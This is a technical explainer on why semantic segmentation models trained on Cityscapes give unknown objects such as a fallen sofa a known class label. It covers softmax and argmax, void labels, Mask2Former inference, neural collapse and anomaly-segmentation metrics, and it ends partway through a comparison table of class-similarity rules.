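# Why segmentation models give every pixel a known class, and what follows when they meet unknown objects

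## What semantic segmentation does and what it assumes

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a class label to every pixel of an image or every point of a laser scan. The labels come from a list that the developers fix before training. For a photograph of a street, the output is a map of the same height and width with one label at each position, such as "road" across the lower half, "car" at the kerb and "sky" at the top. Image classification gives only one label for the whole picture. Instance segmentation separates individual objects, which semantic segmentation does not do, so two overlapping parked cars come out as a single patch of "car". Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, list automated driving, medical imaging and industrial inspection among the fields in which neural networks now perform semantic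 segmentation with high accuracy.

A widely used list of classes for street scenes comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of images taken from a car driving through 50 cities, most of them German. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image including checks. The team defined 30 classes based on how often things occur, how much they matter for the application, how much work they take to annotate and whether older datasets included them. They then dropped the rarest classes from the benchmark, which left 19. Eight are people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven make up the surroundings: road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation, sky, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic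 sign and traffic light. The benchmark therefore leaves out some ordinary things that the annotators outlined, such as caravans, trailers and tunnels.

A model learns the task from pairs of photographs and hand-made label maps. For each pixel, it computes one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score. The task has stayed the same since 2016, though network designs have changed a good deal. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelling road scenes by how a car should treat each region, still describes standard segmentation as giving every pixel one class from a predetermined set.

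The 19 Cityscapes classes include neither furniture nor a class for "something else". If a sofa has fallen onto the road, a conventional model trained on Cityscapes still returns a complete map. It gives the sofa's pixels one of the 19 labels, or several in patches, and nothing in the map's format distinguishes them from the correctly labelled road around them.

*Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example of this error. It shows a photograph containing an object of a kind absent from training, followed by the outputs of two models. A conventional model gives the object's pixels one of the known classes, while the paper's own network marks them as a separate class. One picture can't show how often this happens, but it does show the conventional model assigning a wrong label where one might have expected a gap.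 Zhang and colleagues mention two other possible outcomes, in which the model ignores the region or absorbs it into the background. Both seem to require a label for "nothing in particular", which some label lists contain but the 19 Cityscapes classes do not.

### The closed-set assumption

The complete map is based on the closed-set assumption (some authors write "closed-world"), which is that everything the model meets in use belongs to a known class, meaning a class on its training list. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) states this formally. Let $\Omega = \{1, \ldots, k\}$ be the class list. The assumption is that $\Omega$ contains the true label $y_i$ of every training sample and the true label $\hat{y}_i$ of every test sample.

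Developers can make the condition on training samples true by leaving out whatever does not fit. Careful training cannot guarantee the condition on later samples, because a street may contain an object outside the known classes, such as a sofa. The review notes that the assumption makes decision boundaries easy to define, because the classes divide the whole space of possible inputs into $k$ regions. But those regions also cover inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

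The vocabulary comes from work on classifying whole images. In 2013 Scheirer and colleagues formalised open set recognition, in which a system must reject inputs from classes absent from its training. They defined "open space risk" as the risk of labelling data that lie far from the known training samples. Bendale and Boult point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that this definition did not specify how to measure "far", or in which space. They applied the idea to deep networks and measured distance between the activations just before the final output. They attribute these networks' errors on unknown inputs to a closed design that allows a choice only among known classes. In their illustrations, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes labels a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark.

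Hong, Li and colleagues (2022) state in *GOSS* that segmentation assumes training and test data share one set of object classes, and that this assumption rarely holds in practice. *Fully Convolutional Open Set Segmentation* (2020) describes the same failure in remote sensing images, so it is not limited to traffic scenes. A classifier can reject a whole image, but this is less useful in segmentation, where most of the image may still be familiar. If a street scene contains a sofa, for example, a useful map keeps the road labels and leaves the sofa unlabelled.

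An object is "unknown" here if it is absent from the class list, even if it appears in the training photographs. The Cityscapes annotators had a catch-all for movable objects that fit no other class, such as luggage, animals, chairs and tables. A sofa would presumably have gone there too, under a void label that is ignored in training and scoring. In *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation*, Sodano, Magistri and colleagues (2024) divide the unknown objects in their test dataset, PANIC, by whether they appear in the training set. Garbage bins and parking meters are "known unknowns" because such things appear in the void areas of the training images. Electric scooters, recumbent bicycles and forklifts are "unknown unknowns" because they are absent from the training set. Developers can train on the known unknowns as an extra "other" class, but, as Bendale and Boult argue, nobody can train on examples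 of every object that might turn up.

### New conditions and new classes

A model can also fail on a street that contains only known classes. Cordts and colleagues recorded only in spring, summer and autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. A snow-covered road looks unlike any road in the training images, but a better model would still label it correctly, because "road" is one of the 19 classes. The sofa belongs to none of them, so even a more accurate model with the same 19 outputs cannot label it correctly.

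Both cases are distribution shift, a difference between training data and the data met in use. The 2020 review by Zhang and colleagues keeps them apart by tying them to separate assumptions: the closed-world assumption, and the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. (Strictly, a new class breaks both, since a new label also changes the joint distribution of images and labels.)

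A network's accuracy can vary with the weather even within Cityscapes. When Cordts and colleagues trained a network on their 500 validation images, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher on test images from cold, cloudy weather than on the whole test set, and 0.9 points lower on images from warm, sunny weather. They suspect that the softer light helped. These scores still cover only objects in the listed classes.

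Test sets for unknown objects often mix the two shifts. Shoeb and colleagues compare methods on two test sets. LostAndFound-NoKnown contains 1,043 images with obstacles from seven categories and resembles Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and location. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark for finding unknown objects, has 327 images with 31 distinct obstacles, and some of the images show night or snow. A method may do badly on the SegmentMeIfYouCan images because of the obstacles or because of conditions such as snow, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Zhang and colleagues separate the shifts better in *VOLA* by evaluating "visual shift" and "semantic novelty" on different datasets, although their real-world novelty test still combines unfamiliar objects with a move from simulated to real images.

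### Names for the tasks that relax the assumption

If a deer stands next to the sofa, the scene contains two unknown classes, because animals are not on the Cityscapes list either. The tasks differ in what they require for these classes.

| Task | Required output |
|---|---|
| Closed-set semantic segmentation | One of the 19 classes for every pixel, sofa and deer included |
| Anomaly segmentation | A two-valued map: sofa and deer "unknown", all the rest "known" |
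| Open-set segmentation | The 19 classes for the rest of the scene, "unknown" for sofa and deer |
| Open-world segmentation | The 19 classes for the rest, one new class for the sofa and another for the deer |

For open-world segmentation, Sodano and colleagues' PANIC paper adds the requirement that new classes stay consistent across images, so a second deer in a later image must be assigned to the same new class as the first. Hong and colleagues require unknown pixels to be grouped only within each image, so sheep, rails and grass form separate patches, but these groups don't have to carry over to the next image.

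Authors do not agree on these names. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for a rare or unusual member of a known class, such as an odd type of vehicle, and call objects from unknown classes "out-of-distribution". They also use "open-world segmentation" for detecting known and unknown objects together, which the table lists as open-set. The PANIC paper treats open-set and anomaly segmentation as equivalent, on the grounds that all such models build on a closed-set one and output the known classes anyway. It also notes that two papers, one of them by the same authors, used different names for the task of discovering several new classes, "open-set" in one and "open-world" in the other.

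Some of this is harmless, but the definition of "anomaly" can change a result. A strange-looking lorry is an anomaly in Shoeb and colleagues' sense, but it still has a correct label, "truck", so a method that flags it in a test for unknown classes has raised a false alarm. The distinction between open-set and open-world has so far affected evaluation less than it should. According to Shoeb and colleagues, benchmarks with labels for both known and unknown objects are lacking, so researchers usually use one dataset to measure performance on unknown objects and another to measure accuracy on the known classes.

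### How researchers score the output

The standard score for known classes is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, say road, it divides the pixels that are road both in the model's map and in the annotation by the pixels that are road in at least one of them:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts correct road pixels, $FP$ other pixels wrongly labelled road, and $FN$ road pixels that received another label. The mean IoU over all classes, called mIoU, keeps large, easy classes from dominating the score. Cordts and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most frequent training label. It reached 80% IoU on road, but its mIoU was about 10%.

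Under the Cityscapes rules, mIoU does not measure how a model handles a sofa, because sofa pixels are void and void pixels do not enter the score. Suppose an image has 150 pixels of road, 50 of sidewalk and 20 of sofa. A model labels 145 road pixels and 45 sidewalk pixels correctly, but labels the other five road pixels as sidewalk and the other five sidewalk pixels as road. It also labels all 20 sofa pixels as road. Road scores 145/155, or 94%, and sidewalk scores 45/55, or 82%, for an mIoU of 88%. If the sofa pixels counted as false road pixels, the road score would fall to 145/175, or 83%.

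Tests for unknown objects use an anomaly score for each pixel, which should be higher for unknown objects than for known classes. Suppose a method ranks the 220 pixels from highest score to lowest in this order: 15 sofa pixels, 10 known, 4 sofa, 90 known, 1 sofa, 100 known. Three measures summarise this ranking.

- AUROC is the chance that a random unknown pixel outranks a random known one. Of the 20 × 200 = 4,000 possible pairs, the sofa pixel ranks higher in 3,860, which gives 96.5%.
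- FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Catching 19 of the 20 sofa pixels means flagging 10 of the 200 known ones, or 5%. Lower is better.
- Average precision (AP; many papers write AUPR or AUPRC) starts from precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are unknown. Precision is 100% down to the fifteenth sofa pixel, 66% at the nineteenth and 17% at the last. Averaged over all 20, it comes to 89%.

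Real images contain far more known pixels than unknown ones. With ten times as many known pixels in the same proportions, AUROC and FPR95 do not change, but AP falls to 78%. At the threshold that catches 19 sofa pixels, only 16% of the flagged pixels are sofa, down from 66%. This is why Shoeb and colleagues prefer AP to AUROC, though they consider FPR95 more relevant to safety. Sodano and colleagues leave out AUROC because two models with equal values can differ widely in how clearly they separate known from unknown. Hong and colleagues still list AUROC among the standard measures, and it is often the only one given for older results.

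AP and FPR95 can also disagree sharply. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a method abbreviated LR has the second-best AP, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%, which means that catching 95% of the unknown pixels would require flagging every known pixel too. That can only happen if more than 5% of the unknown pixels are at or very near the bottom of the ranking, so the method finds most of the unknown area very well and misses the rest.

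All of these measures count pixels, so a sofa close to the car affects the score far more than the same sofa in the distance. Some benchmarks also score connected regions, so each object counts once, whatever its size. The two kinds of score can differ widely. On the hidden test images of PANIC, the network that Sodano and colleagues propose reaches an AP of 95.7%, but only 31.2% on a region-based F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

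## How the output layer and the training labels force a known class

A conventional segmentation model gives the sofa a known label because its last few operations compute a score for each known class and pick the highest. The training labels make this worse, because they contain no example of a pixel for which every score should be low.

### From feature vector to label

Take a pixel in the middle of the sofa. After most of the network's layers have processed the image, the pixel has a feature vector $f$, a list of numbers that depends on the pixel and its surroundings. The last layer has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, with values that come from training. From these it computes a raw score, the logit:

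$$z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$$

A Cityscapes model has 19 logits per pixel, and each can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, a paper that proposes a replacement for softmax, give the usual formula, which for $K$ classes is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Argmax then picks the class with the highest probability:

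$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} p_k$$

The argmax ranges over only the $K$ known classes, so the result is a known class whatever the logits are. The sofa's label depends on how its feature vector lies relative to the weight vectors. Even an exact tie produces a label, since software typically returns the first of the tied classes.

Argmax alone is enough to force the choice of a known class, though people often blame softmax. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so taking the argmax of the logits directly would produce an identical map. Softmax does affect the confidence that accompanies the label. With 19 classes, the highest probability can never fall below 1/19, or about 5%, because the 19 probabilities sum to one. A developer could add a rule that leaves a pixel blank when its highest probability is below some threshold, but a conventional model has no such rule.

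### Probabilities that take a known class for granted

*Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov, 2021) describes the standard output at each pixel as a point in the $K$-dimensional probability simplex, the set of all lists of $K$ non-negative numbers that sum to one. The list has no entry for "none of these", so $p_{\text{truck}}$ is best read as the conditional probability that the pixel is part of a truck, given that it belongs to one of the $K$ classes.

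The condition can hide a great deal. Suppose a well-informed observer gives a sofa pixel a 90% chance of being none of the known classes, an 8% chance of being truck and a 2% chance of being road. Given that the pixel is known, truck has a probability of 0.08/0.10 = 80% and road 20%. A blurry pixel that is certainly either truck or road could have exactly the same two numbers. More generally, let $u$ be the probability of "none of these" and let $c_k$ be the share of class $k$ among the known classes. Then

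$$P(y = k \mid y \in \{1,\ldots,K\}) = \frac{(1-u)\,c_k}{(1-u)\sum_j c_j} = c_k$$

and $u$ has dropped out (as long as it is below 1). Softmax probabilities could therefore be perfectly accurate about the known classes and still contain no information on whether the object is known at all.

Something similar happens to the logits. The table shows a model with only three classes.

| Logits for road, truck, vegetation | Softmax probabilities | Label |
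|---|---|---|
| (2, 8, 1) | 0.002, 0.997, 0.001 | truck |
| (−4, 2, −5) | 0.002, 0.997, 0.001 | truck |
| (−4, −3.9, −5) | 0.404, 0.447, 0.149 | truck |

The logits (−4, 2, −5) are the logits (2, 8, 1) with 6 subtracted from each. Adding any constant $c$ to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the same factor appears above and below the fraction line:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

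The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. In both cases, truck's logit is 6 above road's and 7 above vegetation's, which gives truck a probability of 0.997. If lower logits mean weaker evidence, the pixel with (−4, 2, −5) has weak evidence for every class, only slightly stronger for truck, but its probabilities look like strong evidence for truck. In the last row, truck leads by only 0.1 and its low probability of 0.447 reflects the uncertainty, but the pixel is still labeled truck.

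Whether lower logits mean weaker evidence has to be tested. The softmax formula fixes no zero point, so a logit of 2 is low only compared with the logits the same network gives real trucks. Shoeb and colleagues tested this indirectly on a model that reached 83% mIoU on Cityscapes and was built on the image network DINOv2. They compared two anomaly scores that need no extra training. One flags pixels whose highest logit is low, so it depends on the level of the logits. The other uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when they are evenly spread and depends only on the gaps between logits. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the highest logit reached an AP of 60.2%, against 36.9% for entropy. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, the two tied at 42.7%, although the highest logit had the better region-based F1 score, 21.9% against 15.0%. The level that softmax removes therefore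 seems to contain useful information about unknown objects, at least on one of the two test sets.

The requirement that the probabilities sum to one is a design choice. Herta and Voigt replace softmax with a layer that has a fixed reference point, or prototype, for each class. The probability of class $k$ is $e^{-\beta d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the distance from the network's output to the prototype and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how fast the probability falls. With $\beta = 2$ and distances of 3, 2 and 3 to the prototypes for road, truck and vegetation, the probabilities are about 0.002, 0.018 and 0.002, which leaves nearly 98% for none of the three classes. Dividing the three numbers by their sum, as softmax does with its exponentials, would raise the probability of truck from 0.018 to 0.79.

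This did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where Herta and Voigt report 98.8% with either layer. They also trained a network with their layer on some of the ImageNet classes and showed it images from the others, and the highest probability was mostly low. These tests used whole images, so they are only suggestive for segmentation. An argmax over 0.002, 0.018 and 0.002 would still return truck, so low probabilities for every class only help if a later step uses them.

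### What cross-entropy training rewards

Training sets the weights by comparing the probabilities with the annotators' labels. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which Cheng and colleagues write as a sum over the pixels $i$ of an image:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the annotated class of pixel $i$, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. Suppose a pixel has the logits (2, 8, 1), so the model gives truck a probability of 0.997. The pixel adds 0.003 to the loss if the annotators marked it as truck, and about 6 if they marked it as road.

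Training then changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect on each logit follows from the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the annotated class and 0 for the others. For the pixel marked as road, the derivatives are −0.9975 for road, 0.9966 for truck and 0.0009 for vegetation. A training step moves each logit against its derivative, so the logit for road goes up and the one for truck goes down.

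The three derivatives sum to zero at every pixel, because the probabilities and the targets each sum to one. The loss therefore never pushes all of a pixel's logits down together. The overall level of the logits can still differ from pixel to pixel, because training also changes the feature vectors, and this may be why Shoeb and colleagues found the highest logit informative. But cross-entropy sets no target for that level, so any information in it about unknown objects is a by-product of training.

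The labels also limit what the model can learn. Every pixel in the sum has exactly one correct class, so the loss always falls when the probability of that one of the $K$ classes rises. Training the model to give low scores to all $K$ classes would require a different kind of example, most obviously the pixels that the annotators could not assign to a known class.

### What the void label covers and how developers use it

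Cityscapes has many such pixels. Its annotators had three void classes, which the supplement by Cordts and colleagues defines as follows:

- "Dynamic" is the catch-all for movable things, presumably including sofas.
- "Static" is for fixed things that fit no other class, such as mountains, street lights and the backs of traffic signs, and for areas too distant or too hidden to identify.
- "Ground" is for horizontal surfaces that are hard to classify, such as zones that cars and pedestrians share.

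Special labels also mark parts of the image that show no street, such as the visible part of the recording car and a five-pixel strip along the image border.

Cordts and colleagues also told annotators to choose a void label wherever the content was unclear. According to the supplement, void pixels "do not induce any gradient" in the networks that the team trained itself. The cross-entropy sum skips these pixels, so they do not affect the direction of a training step.

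The formula leaves developers little choice but to skip void pixels, because $p_i(y_i)$ exists only if $y_i$ is one of the $K$ classes. A model with 19 outputs has no probability for "chair" that training could raise. It has none for "guard rail" either, because that annotated class is not among the 19, so developers have to skip those pixels too or assign them to a listed class. They could add an output for "other", as some methods for detecting unknown objects do, but the void pixels would make an odd class because they include luggage, mountains and places where the annotator was unsure.

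Annotators also disagree about where void applies. Cordts and colleagues had 30 images annotated twice, and 96% of the pixels received the same label both times. Excluding pixels that were void in at least one version raised agreement to 98%. This disagreement is a fair reason to clean up void pixels before using them as training examples.

Skipping unlabelled pixels also lets a network learn from incomplete label maps. Besides its 5,000 detailed maps, Cityscapes has 20,000 coarse ones, which annotators drew in less than seven minutes each. The coarse maps cover only 67.5% of the pixels and leave out much of the area near the edges of objects. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the coarse maps alone, again ignoring void pixels, and it reached an mIoU of 58.0% on the test images. The same type of network reached 65.3% with the detailed maps. The network trained on coarse maps can still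 produce a complete and mostly sensible map because an unlabelled strip of road looks much like the labelled road beside it. It labels the sofa in the same way, but none of the classes it can choose from is correct for a sofa.

The model still processes void objects in training. The feature vector of a road pixel depends on its surroundings, so a suitcase on the road affects the features of the road pixels next to it, and those pixels count in the loss. The network may well learn to label road correctly around a suitcase. But the loss excludes the suitcase's own pixels, so the network could label them road, truck or vegetation without changing its training error.

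The benchmark score doesn't correct this, because mIoU also leaves out void pixels, and it can even fall when a model leaves pixels blank. Suppose a model labels 1,000 road pixels correctly, and a new version also leaves unfamiliar-looking pixels blank. The new version correctly leaves 200 suitcase pixels blank, which earns no credit, and wrongly leaves 30 road pixels blank, which count as misses. With no other errors, its IoU for road falls from 100% to 97%. Leaving a pixel blank can raise the score slightly where the model would otherwise have confused two known classes, but finding an unknown object never raises it.

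### Models that classify masks instead of pixels

Many newer models classify regions rather than individual pixels. Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov proposed MaskFormer, which predicts a set of regions and gives each one a class. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) developed it into Mask2Former. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, methods built on this design have four of the five highest APs. The design also appears to have a label beyond the $K$ known classes, which a per-pixel model lacks.

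Mask2Former starts from $N$ learned vectors called queries, 100 by default. From each query $i$ and the image, the network computes two things:

- The class probabilities $p_i$ come from a softmax over $K + 1$ labels: the $K$ known classes and "no object". Shoeb and colleagues call this last label the void class.
- The mask $m_i$ has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel $[h, w]$, which indicates how strongly the pixel belongs to the region.

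The mask values come from a sigmoid, a function that maps each number to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the other masks. Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov found this better than applying a softmax across the masks. With a sigmoid, the values at a pixel need not sum to one, unlike those of a per-pixel softmax, and all 100 masks can be close to zero there.

#### What "no object" means

In training, the extra label "no object" means that a predicted mask matches none of the annotated regions in the image, not that its pixels show something unknown, such as the sofa. For each training image, the procedure pairs every annotated region with the prediction that fits it best. In semantic segmentation, a region consists of all pixels of one class, so a Cityscapes image has at most 19 regions. At least 81 of the 100 predictions therefore have no partner, and their correct label is "no object".

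The loss reflects this meaning. It counts errors in both the class and the mask shape of a prediction with a partner, but only the class error of a prediction without one, whose mask can therefore have any shape. Cheng, Misra and colleagues also give the class error a weight of only 0.1 for predictions without a partner, against 2.0 for those with one.

Mask training could teach the network something about void objects if the training code does not skip void pixels. The annotated masks contain only zeros and ones, so a pixel on a suitcase is zero in all of them. The loss would then push the road mask, the truck mask and every other matched mask towards zero at the suitcase. Per-pixel cross-entropy lacks this kind of training example. It would help more with objects that occur in the void areas of the training images, such as suitcases, than with objects that never appear in those images.

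#### How the usual inference drops the extra label

To produce a label map, the model has to combine the 100 masks. It computes a score for each known class at each pixel by multiplying every mask's probability for the class by the mask's value at the pixel and adding up the results:

$$q[h, w, k] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\, m_i[h, w]$$

Each pixel receives the class $k$ with the highest $q$, where $k$ runs from 1 to $K$. "No object" is label $K + 1$, so no pixel can receive it. Cheng and colleagues explain in the MaskFormer paper that "standard semantic segmentation requires each output pixel to take a label". Mask2Former uses the same procedure.

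Suppose three masks matter at a pixel on the sofa, and the other 97 are zero there.

| Mask | Class probabilities | Value at the pixel | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | road 0.96, no object 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.06 to road |
| B | truck 0.80, no object 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.02 to truck |
| C | no object 1.00 | 0.90 | nothing to any known class |

The result is $q(\text{road}) = 0.06$, $q(\text{truck}) = 0.02$ and zero for the other 17 classes. Road has the highest score, so the model labels the pixel road, just as it would with a score of 0.98. Mask C covers the sofa almost completely but has no effect on the label.

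Including "no object" among the classes scored at each pixel could leave the map blank almost everywhere. In the example, "no object" would correctly get the highest score, about 0.91. But most of the 100 predictions give "no object" the highest probability in every image, and the loss does not control their masks. If 80 of them had a mask value of only 0.05 at an ordinary road pixel, their combined score for "no object" would be about 4, far above the roughly 1 that a clear road mask contributes.

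The forced label is more a convention of semantic segmentation than a limit of the network. Cheng and colleagues use the same MaskFormer design for panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects and lets some pixels stay unlabelled. For that task, they remove masks whose class probability is below 0.8 and masks that other masks largely cover. They say the choice of procedure depends mainly on the evaluation metric. These rules would not reliably leave the sofa unlabelled, though, because they apply to whole masks. In the example, mask A's class probability of 0.96 is above the threshold, and mask A still has the highest product of class probability and mask value at the pixel.

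#### What the scores contain before the argmax

The example assumed low scores on the sofa. *RbA*, by Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, groups pixels by the 19 class scores that Mask2Former gives them in practice, and finds four patterns. A pixel of a known class usually has one high score. A pixel on the border between two known classes has two moderate scores, and a pixel in an ambiguous area has several weak ones. On unknown objects, all the scores are extremely low. They are no more than a few ten-thousandths in the paper's plotted example, so the 0.06 in our sofa example is fairly high by comparison.

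Nayal and colleagues attribute the pattern to specialisation among the queries. They identified the query that normally predicts each class and hid all the others. Accuracy barely changed for most classes and dropped only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. So the network behaves roughly like a set of separate detectors, such as one for road and one for car, and all of them can give low values on an unknown object. They use this to build an anomaly score that doesn't change how the network computes $q$.

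Applying another softmax to the sums can lose this information again. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) tests several ways of computing anomaly scores with Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based network for finding unknown objects. Summing the products as above worked best, and adding the softmax gave poor results. The extra softmax makes the 19 scores sum to one again. In the sofa example, it would give road a score of 0.056, compared with 0.129 at a pixel with $q(\text{road}) = 0.98$ and zero for every other class, so a sixteenfold difference shrinks to a little more than twofold.

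*Maskomaly* (Ackermann and Sakaridis, 2023) found that masks like mask C also exist in practice. In an ordinary Mask2Former network trained only on Cityscapes, some masks regularly cover unknown objects, but the usual inference discards these masks. Using them together with low scores for the known classes, the method reached an AP of 93.4% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan without further training. Class probabilities alone did not separate masks of real objects from noise, so the method needed a validation set with unknown objects and kept the masks that overlapped well with those objects.

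They also report, less encouragingly, that more than half of the unknown pixels in LostAndFound images from the Fishyscapes benchmark belong to the mask of a known class. They define a pixel as belonging to the mask with the highest value there, even if that value is small, so the count may combine two different cases. If the road mask has a value of 0.06 on an obstacle, the argmax discards the information that the score is low, which another method could still use. But if the value is 0.9, the score itself is wrong, and changing the argmax would not help.

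## Which known class an unknown object receives

The output layer picks the known class with the highest logit, which is a weighted sum rather than a distance. That class can differ from the one whose average feature vector lies closest and from the one a person would call most similar. The common explanation that a sofa is labeled a truck because truck is the "nearest" known class can therefore be misleading.

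### Decision regions

Truck beats road at a pixel when its logit is higher, which means that

$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{road}})\cdot f + (b_{\text{truck}} - b_{\text{road}}) > 0$$

The feature vectors that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary. The truck region is the set of points where truck scores higher than each of the other 18 classes, so it has at most 18 flat sides.

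The 19 regions leave no gaps between them, and they have no outer limit either. If a feature vector moves at right angles to every difference between two weight vectors, all gaps between the logits stay the same, and so does the label. The differences among 19 weight vectors span at most 18 dimensions, whereas a feature vector usually has hundreds. With 256 features, at least 238 independent directions have no effect on the label, and a pixel can move along any of them indefinitely without leaving its region. (A region can be bounded if there are only two or three features and other classes surround it. Real networks also can't reach every point, for example because many designs don't allow negative features.)

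A sofa could therefore differ from every truck in the training images along any of those 238 directions and still be in the truck region. The same geometry applies to each mask's feature vector in Mask2Former.

### When the highest score means the nearest average

Suppose a model has two features and two classes. The average feature vector is (1, 0) for road pixels and (3, 3) for truck pixels, and the output layer uses these averages as its weights. The table compares the labels the model gives without offsets and with an offset for each class equal to minus half the squared length of its average vector (−0.5 for road and −9 for truck).

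| Feature vector | Distance to road, truck | Logits without offsets | Label | Logits with offsets | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 3.6 | 1, 3 | truck | 0.5, −6 | road |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 3.2 | 1, 4.5 | truck | 0.5, −4.5 | road |
| (30, −40) | 49.4, 50.8 | 30, −30 | road | 29.5, −39 | road |

Without offsets, the point (1, 0.5) is labeled truck, although it lies much closer to the road average. Truck's weight vector is longer, which raises its score, so even the road average would be labeled truck. The offsets correct this, but the point (30, −40) is still labeled road. It is about 49 from the road average, while the two averages are only 3.6 apart. It gets the road label because the truck average is slightly farther away.

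The reason the offsets work is visible in the formula for the squared distance to the average $\mu_k$ of class $k$:

$$\|f - \mu_k\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\,\mu_k \cdot f + \|\mu_k\|^2$$

Because $\|f\|^2$ is the same for every class, the nearest average is the one with the highest $\mu_k \cdot f - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2$. A linear layer computes this score if its weights are the class averages and its offsets are $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_k\|^2$. Multiplying all weights and offsets by the same positive number does not change any label. If all the averages have the same length, the offsets are equal and do not affect the label.

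Cross-entropy training could also produce other values, such as weights of (1, 0) for road and (2, 0) for truck, with offsets of 0 and −2. Truck then has the higher logit whenever the first feature exceeds 2, so both class averages get the correct label. A sofa pixel at (1, 5) is labelled road, with logits of 1 for road and 0 for truck, although it lies 5 away from the road average and only 2.8 from the truck average. Its second feature is closer to the truck average, but this doesn't affect the label because that feature's weight is zero for both classes.

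### Neural collapse

Some image classifiers do come close to the nearest-average rule. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 models on seven image-classification datasets and kept training after nearly all training images had the correct label. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

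- The feature vectors of each class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The weight vectors line up with these averages.
- The network's label approaches that of the nearest class average.

They also prove that if a linear output layer is optimal in either of two standard senses, the first two properties imply the other two. The last step of the proof is the expansion above, where the squared-length terms cancel because the lengths are equal.

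The proof holds for any feature vector, including a sofa's. Papyan and colleagues measured how often the network and the nearest-average rule disagreed, and the share fell towards zero, but they used only test images of known classes. Most of these images presumably have features near one of the averages, where many different linear rules agree. In the two-feature example, the last set of weights labels both averages correctly but still disagrees with the nearest-average rule at (1, 5). An unknown object's features may well lie between the averages or far from all of them, where a small departure from the ideal geometry can change the label.

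An unknown object may not have a nearest known class. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), a paper on networks that learn several tasks in sequence, considers unknown data whose features are on average at right angles to all the centred class averages. Under neural collapse and without offsets, the average output for such data gives every class the same probability. When features are measured from the overall average, a point at right angles to all the class averages is also equally far from each of them. Individual samples still deviate slightly from this position, and argmax gives each one a label based on its deviation.

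Segmentation networks also meet the conditions for neural collapse less well. These conditions include noise-free labels and training past zero error, according to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024). Cityscapes labels contain noise because its annotators sometimes disagreed. Incomplete training may matter less, because *MahaVar* (2026) reports that trends towards collapse appear in many network designs well before collapse is complete.

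Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* that the angles between class averages, and between weight vectors, vary much more in segmentation than in image classification. They say this is because segmentation classes are related by context and some cover far more pixels than others. The unequal angles seem to help, since fixing the output weights in a symmetric arrangement with equal angles lowered the score from 44.5 to 43.6 on the image dataset ADE20K, and from 27.8 to 26.5 on ScanNet200, a set of 3D indoor scans.

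These measurements are of angles, not of how often a segmentation model's label matches the nearest average. Suitable offsets could still make the two match when the angles are unequal, but without symmetry a match isn't guaranteed. Zhong and colleagues also report that the averages of rare classes are close together. If the averages for truck, bus and train are close together in a Cityscapes model, a small change in the sofa's features could switch its label from one of these classes to another.

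### The class-similarity experiment

In their paper on class similarity, Sodano and colleagues tested several rules for choosing the known class most similar to an unknown object. They used a version of a driving dataset in which trains and motorcycles are unknown, so no training image contains either. A hand-made table lists "truck" as the correct answer for trains and "car" for motorcycles. They measured the share of pixels for which each rule gave the correct answer.

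| Rule | Motorcycle pixels matched to car | Train pixels matched to truck |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation (their term for the logit) | 39.9% | 27.6% |
| Nearest class average | 54.3% | 42.1% |
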